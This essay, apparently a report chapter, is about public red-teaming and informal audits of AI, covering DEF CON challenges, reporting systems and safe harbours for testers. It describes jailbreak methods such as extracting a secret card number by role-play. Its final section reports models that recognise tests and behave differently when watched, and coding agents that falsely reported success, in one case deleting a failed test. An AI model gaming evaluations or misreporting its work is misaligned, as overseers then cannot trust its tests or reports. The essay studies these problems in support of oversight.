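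Deportation is a newer kind of threat, and it is harder to turn into publicity. The US government has tried to make Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), deportable because of the group's lobbying and advocacy, which the Secretary of State considers a danger to American free speech. Ahmed sued to prevent this. According to CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026), a federal judge dismissed the suit on 8 September 2026 because an appeal ruling in another case meant she had no power to hear it. She wrote that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action". CCDH is not a neutral source on its own chief executive, but it quotes the judge's order directly. CCDH has asked her to keep Ahmed's temporary protection from detention in place.

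## What could such work add to the oversight of AI?

Protecting informal auditors from lawsuits, account bans and deportation matters more if their work adds to the testing that researchers, companies and regulators already do. Supporters say these auditors warn of failures nobody is measuring yet, give formal auditors better questions, and help the public understand automated systems. A series of events at DEF CON, the yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas, is a good test of these claims because the organisers published results and then changed the rules in response to problems.

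### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

At a hacker convention in August 2023, the Generative Red Team Challenge let 2,244 people take turns trying to make chatbots misbehave. AI Village, which arranges AI events at such conventions, ran it with two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the eight companies whose models the players tested, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. This was not strictly an informal audit, because the companies had agreed to take part. But it tested what a crowd can find, since people at the convention could queue for a seat.

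Each player had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Code names hid which company had made each model. One task was to extract an imaginary credit card number that the model was supposed to keep secret. A student succeeded by telling the model that the number was the student's name and then asking, "What is my name?" Players sent their successful conversations to a human judge, who awarded points.

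OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, which covers more than 17,000 conversations. The most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use. Players asked a model to play a role or write a story, or spoke as if they were experts, and the model agreed with false claims. The organisers concluded that people who weren't trying to trick a model could get wrong answers in the same way, just by mentioning their opinions in conversation.

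That is a useful finding, and specialists looking for elaborate attacks might have missed it. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence, told ITPro Today that public events bring in a wider range of views than a typical professional red team does. For example, the researcher Avijit Ghosh pointed out that at least one model failed to treat India's caste system as discriminatory, which a small team in San Francisco could easily have overlooked.

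Another of the organisers' conclusions is much weaker. They reported that the chatbots, unlike social media, did not radicalise users who wrote aggressive messages, and mostly matched their tone. But the participants were playing for points for 50 minutes, not changing their politics, so the event couldn't show what months of conversation would do. The studies of YouTube also give a more mixed picture of social media than this comparison assumes.

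Readers also cannot tell which company's model did worst. The published conversations are not labelled by company, and the models were not comparable anyway, because some had little safety training and others had extra layers of protection. The DEF CON report therefore put no pressure on any one company, unlike *Gender Shades*, which named the companies it tested.

### What the points rewarded

Eryk Salvaggio attended the event with the artists' group ARRG!, which was showing videos at the front of the room. In Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*, he treats the contest's rules as a guide to what its designers valued. Beginners could score by using attacks from a list of known methods, while inventing a new one might take the whole session and earn nothing. A player who wanted to try all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each. Returning players got a new identity every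 time, and Salvaggio says that people used this to work out the answers in one session and repeat them quickly in the next.

He would have removed the time limit and let small groups work together on one new attack, though he admits they might have produced nothing. He is right that the rules discouraged invention. But he also says the game favoured accidents over attacks, and the organisers' best finding was about accidents, so his version would have suited a different aim.

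The list of tasks limited the contest more seriously than the time limit did. The organisers had chosen the topics beforehand, so a player who found another kind of failure had no reason to pursue it. The contest could reveal new ways to produce harms that someone had already thought of, but it was poorly designed for giving early warning of others.

Salvaggio suggests that artists might be a "cultural red team" who challenge the unspoken assumptions of the people in a room, though he concedes that this may be self-aggrandising. At DEF CON the group asked whom security was for, and whether people harmed by a product should have to help its maker fix it. He compares this to companies spilling oil and leaving the people on the coast to clean it up. Testers checking chatbots against a list of forbidden outputs would not have raised that objection. But the name "red team" is misleading, because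 a red team looks for failures in a system, and the group's argument would be just as good if every chatbot in the room had behaved perfectly.

### From screenshots to statistics

The 2024 event was smaller and stricter. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested a single language model, OLMo, made by the Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that OLMo's behaviour departed from its model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, they also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad answers.

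The second requirement matters because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If somebody tries a prompt once and it fails, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it fails in 12 of 20 tries, the interval is about 36% to 81%, which is still wide but shows the maker that the failure was not a fluke. The 20 tries have to come after the prompt is chosen, because a player who tries hundreds of prompts and reports the one with the worst results will exaggerate the fault.

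People from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and decided whether to change the model's documentation. The village paid 48 people a total of $7,850, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event, according to DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*. This is some evidence that newcomers can contribute, although it is one person among nearly 500.

Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, became a harsher critic than Salvaggio. In his almanack essay, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", he argues that the public cannot properly red-team a model when nobody has clearly written down what it is meant to do. He wants permanent programmes through which anyone can report a flaw in a model or in the tests used on it. Before the 2025 event, AI Village conceded that the earlier findings had been difficult for companies to use at scale, and announced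 that participants would write better tests instead.

### Do auditors take up the questions?

The strongest support for the claim about better questions comes from outside DEF CON. Buolamwini's mask led to *Gender Shades*, a viral photograph led Twitter's researchers to test the company's cropping program, and Shipt workers' screenshots led to a study of their pay. In each case, an informal finding gave researchers something precise to measure, though they sometimes found a milder problem than the complaint had suggested.

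The evidence from organised contests is thinner. Cattell says the 2024 participants wrote better security tests than the existing ones, but he was judging his own event. NIST, the American standards agency, concluded from a separate competition that such contests help evaluators understand what attacks dedicated adversaries can find, particularly against models that resist known attacks.

Singapore's government has organised its own contests. In the first, people from nine Asian countries tested language models for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). This is a good use of a crowd, because academic audits have mostly been in English. In the 2026 contest, more than 80 participants from 14 countries looked for AI applications that leak data.

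Some of the questions that came up around ARRG!'s stand could also become formal audits. One person asked why image tools censored women kissing women but not men kissing men. To test this, an auditor could write 200 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described women or men, run each prompt several times, and count how often the filter blocked each version. This would cost little and would either confirm or refute the complaint. The question of whether anyone could ever eliminate bias from AI may matter more, but an audit can't answer it.

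### What do visitors learn?

Counting the people who saw a work is much easier than finding out what they learned from it. Salvaggio reports that many visitors to ARRG!'s stand had never typed a prompt, and that his voice was sore by Sunday from talking to them. He thought the artists got little attention from "the most important people in the room" but plenty from everybody else. The contest's organisers reached more powerful people. Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that they shared their results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. Neither Salvaggio nor Crouse shows that anybody understood chatbots better afterwards.

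A memorable work can also leave people believing something false, especially if a museum or newspaper describes it wrongly, as some did with ImageNet Roulette and Bridle's salt circle.

A museum could cheaply test whether a work informs or misleads its visitors by asking a random half of them a few factual questions on the way in and the other half the same questions on the way out. For ImageNet Roulette, one question might be whether the labels came from a commercial product. If more people got this wrong on the way out than on the way in, the work would have misled visitors.

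### Where can a member of the public report a flaw?

Someone who finds a fault in an AI model and wants it fixed should report it in enough detail for another person to repeat the test. The report should give the exact model and version, the prompt and settings, the date, and the number of tries, including those in which nothing went wrong. Neither Southen's film stills nor Swanson's pictures of Loab came with all of these details.

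Reporting a problem with an AI system is harder than it should be. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems. Several of the companies' systems cover only security vulnerabilities. Google's accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Someone who noticed that a chatbot was ruder about one nationality than another could reasonably give up on reporting it.

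Longpre and Zhu's team built a single form to replace this search. It has six required questions and produces a report that the sender can keep or send to several companies, agencies and databases at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes that coordination centres tag each report, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report about one of its models. Sharing reports matters because the same trick often works on models from different companies, yet the FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that companies pass reports on to competitors.

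It is too early to know whether the new form leads to more reports or faster repairs. An easier form will probably attract more bad reports, which people will have to read. At the 2024 DEF CON event, judges worked nonstop all weekend to assess submissions from fewer than 500 people.

A form also can't make a company reply. The Allen Institute volunteered to have its panel rule on reports, whereas New York's financial regulator could make Goldman Sachs explain its Apple Card decisions. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires a state office to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers. But the law limits that term to very grave events, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, so a copied film still or a biased filter would not qualify. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees, not outside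 testers.

A modest rule would require companies to say, within a fixed time, whether they had reproduced a reported failure and how often it occurred. If the rule covered only reports that already include repeated tries, companies would not have to answer every complaint based on a single screenshot.

### Who pays the testers?

The players in 2023 were unpaid, except for the winners, who received a graphics card. Salvaggio thought the event could feel, "uncharitably", like an unpaid focus group, and he blamed the companies for this, not the volunteers who ran it. The 2024 bounties averaged $164 per recipient, or about $16 per participant, which is very little for a weekend of skilled work.

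Artists made a similar complaint about OpenAI in November 2024. A group with early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they said OpenAI had invited them as testers and creative partners but was using them for unpaid labour and publicity. OpenAI suspended access within hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use Sora. Other artists in the programme disagreed with the protest, and the protesters said they did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

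OpenAI's reply doesn't answer the complaint, since work can be voluntary and unpaid and still be valuable to a company. But people often accept free access to a new tool as a fair exchange, and artists who enjoyed using Sora had no reason to feel cheated. The letter's more serious objection was that participants needed OpenAI's approval before sharing the videos they made. A tester under that condition cannot publish a failure without the company's consent, however well the company pays. In contrast, participants earned OLMo's bounties by showing that the public needed to know something about the model.

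### A promise not to punish testers

Account closures and legal threats have both harmed informal audits, so a promise not to sue would solve only part of the problem. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) therefore asked AI companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow set rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalise those people's accounts, and to reinstate any closed by mistake.

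At the time, several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which made the protection much weaker. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

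The proposal's evidence of harm comes mainly from its own authors and their colleagues. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withhold most of the details to protect those involved, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspensions were reasonable. The case they describe is that of Southen, who is one of the authors.

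It is hard to tell a tester from someone who wants to misuse the model and calls it research. Longpre and Kapoor's team suggest that universities or non-profits could approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that companies could review suspensions through an open appeals process. Advance approval would suit academics better than artists, who might have to persuade a university to vouch for them. An appeals process based only on what a person had done would be fairer to both.

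The proposed rules would also exclude much of the best-known informal work. Testers would have to report a fault to the company promptly, and might have to keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days. They could not disrupt a service or deliberately use other people's data. The proposal covers only AI developers, but applying its rules more widely suggests which works they would fit.

| Work | Would it meet the proposed rules? |
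|---|---|
| Southen's film stills | Yes, if he had told Midjourney first and respected any waiting period |
| Weckert's traffic jam | Doubtful, because a false jam could mislead drivers |
| The fake dating site Lovely Faces | No, because it used strangers' names and portraits |
| Cones on robotaxis | No, because it put the cars out of service |

These exclusions are mostly sensible, because no company should have to promise to tolerate people stopping its cars. But tactical media depend on surprise, and a waiting period would remove it. Artists would have to choose between protection and the kind of publicity that has sometimes got faults fixed.

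A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. Some tests of image generators could produce pictures that are illegal even to possess, and an artist who made one to prove a point could be prosecuted.

### What outsiders cannot reach

No matter how good the rules are, members of the public can test a model only once they have access to it. They can warn of a problem before anyone has measured it, but usually only after people have started running into it. OpenAI had invited the Sora protesters to use the model, and it cut off access as soon as they shared it with others.

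Official testers can also be denied access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without giving it to the British government's testing body. Safe harbours and reporting forms would not have given that body access.

Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are much better suited to repeatable tests than commercial image generators, which may change or disappear. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can test such a model without relying on an account that could be closed, and can keep the same version for years.

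### When a model recognises a test

A growing weakness of official tests is that models often recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

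Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer who posts as cheema complains that the company says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because the 43% could include anything from slightly more careful answers to faked ones.

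In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

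If models behave better when they detect a test, ordinary use might reveal faults that staged tests miss. A request for help with a tax form is unlikely to look like a test. Millions of ordinary users also ask for things that testers would not think of, in many more languages than testers use.

But models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real work. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and true and false explanations shifted the results in opposite directions. Some models may therefore fail a test because they have misunderstood its purpose, which would make them look more dangerous than they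 are in use.

Outsiders can study ordinary use if people share their records. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. At that rate, someone who used such an agent for 50 sessions would have nearly a two in three chance of encountering at least one such case, if the sessions were independent.

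But users can encounter a case without noticing it. A user who trusts a positive summary will not report the missing test, and Zhang's team found these cases by searching the records, not by waiting for complaints. Ordinary users are better placed to notice visible failures, such as a cropped face or a smaller pay packet.

Artists may have less of an advantage here than other users. Asking a chatbot for a secret credit card number, or an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando, is unusual, and a model that is good at spotting tests might well recognise these as tests. To avoid this, an artist would have to use the model for real work over a long period and keep everything, much as Scourti emailed herself her diary for ten months.

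No one has yet tested whether informal audits catch faults that models conceal in staged tests. To test this fairly, researchers could measure one behaviour, such as false claims of success, in both an official evaluation and records that volunteers had agreed to share. Before sharing the results, they would ask the volunteers which failures they had noticed. If the records contained many more failures than the evaluation and the volunteers had noticed hardly any, the records would be worth collecting, but nobody could rely on users to report failures.
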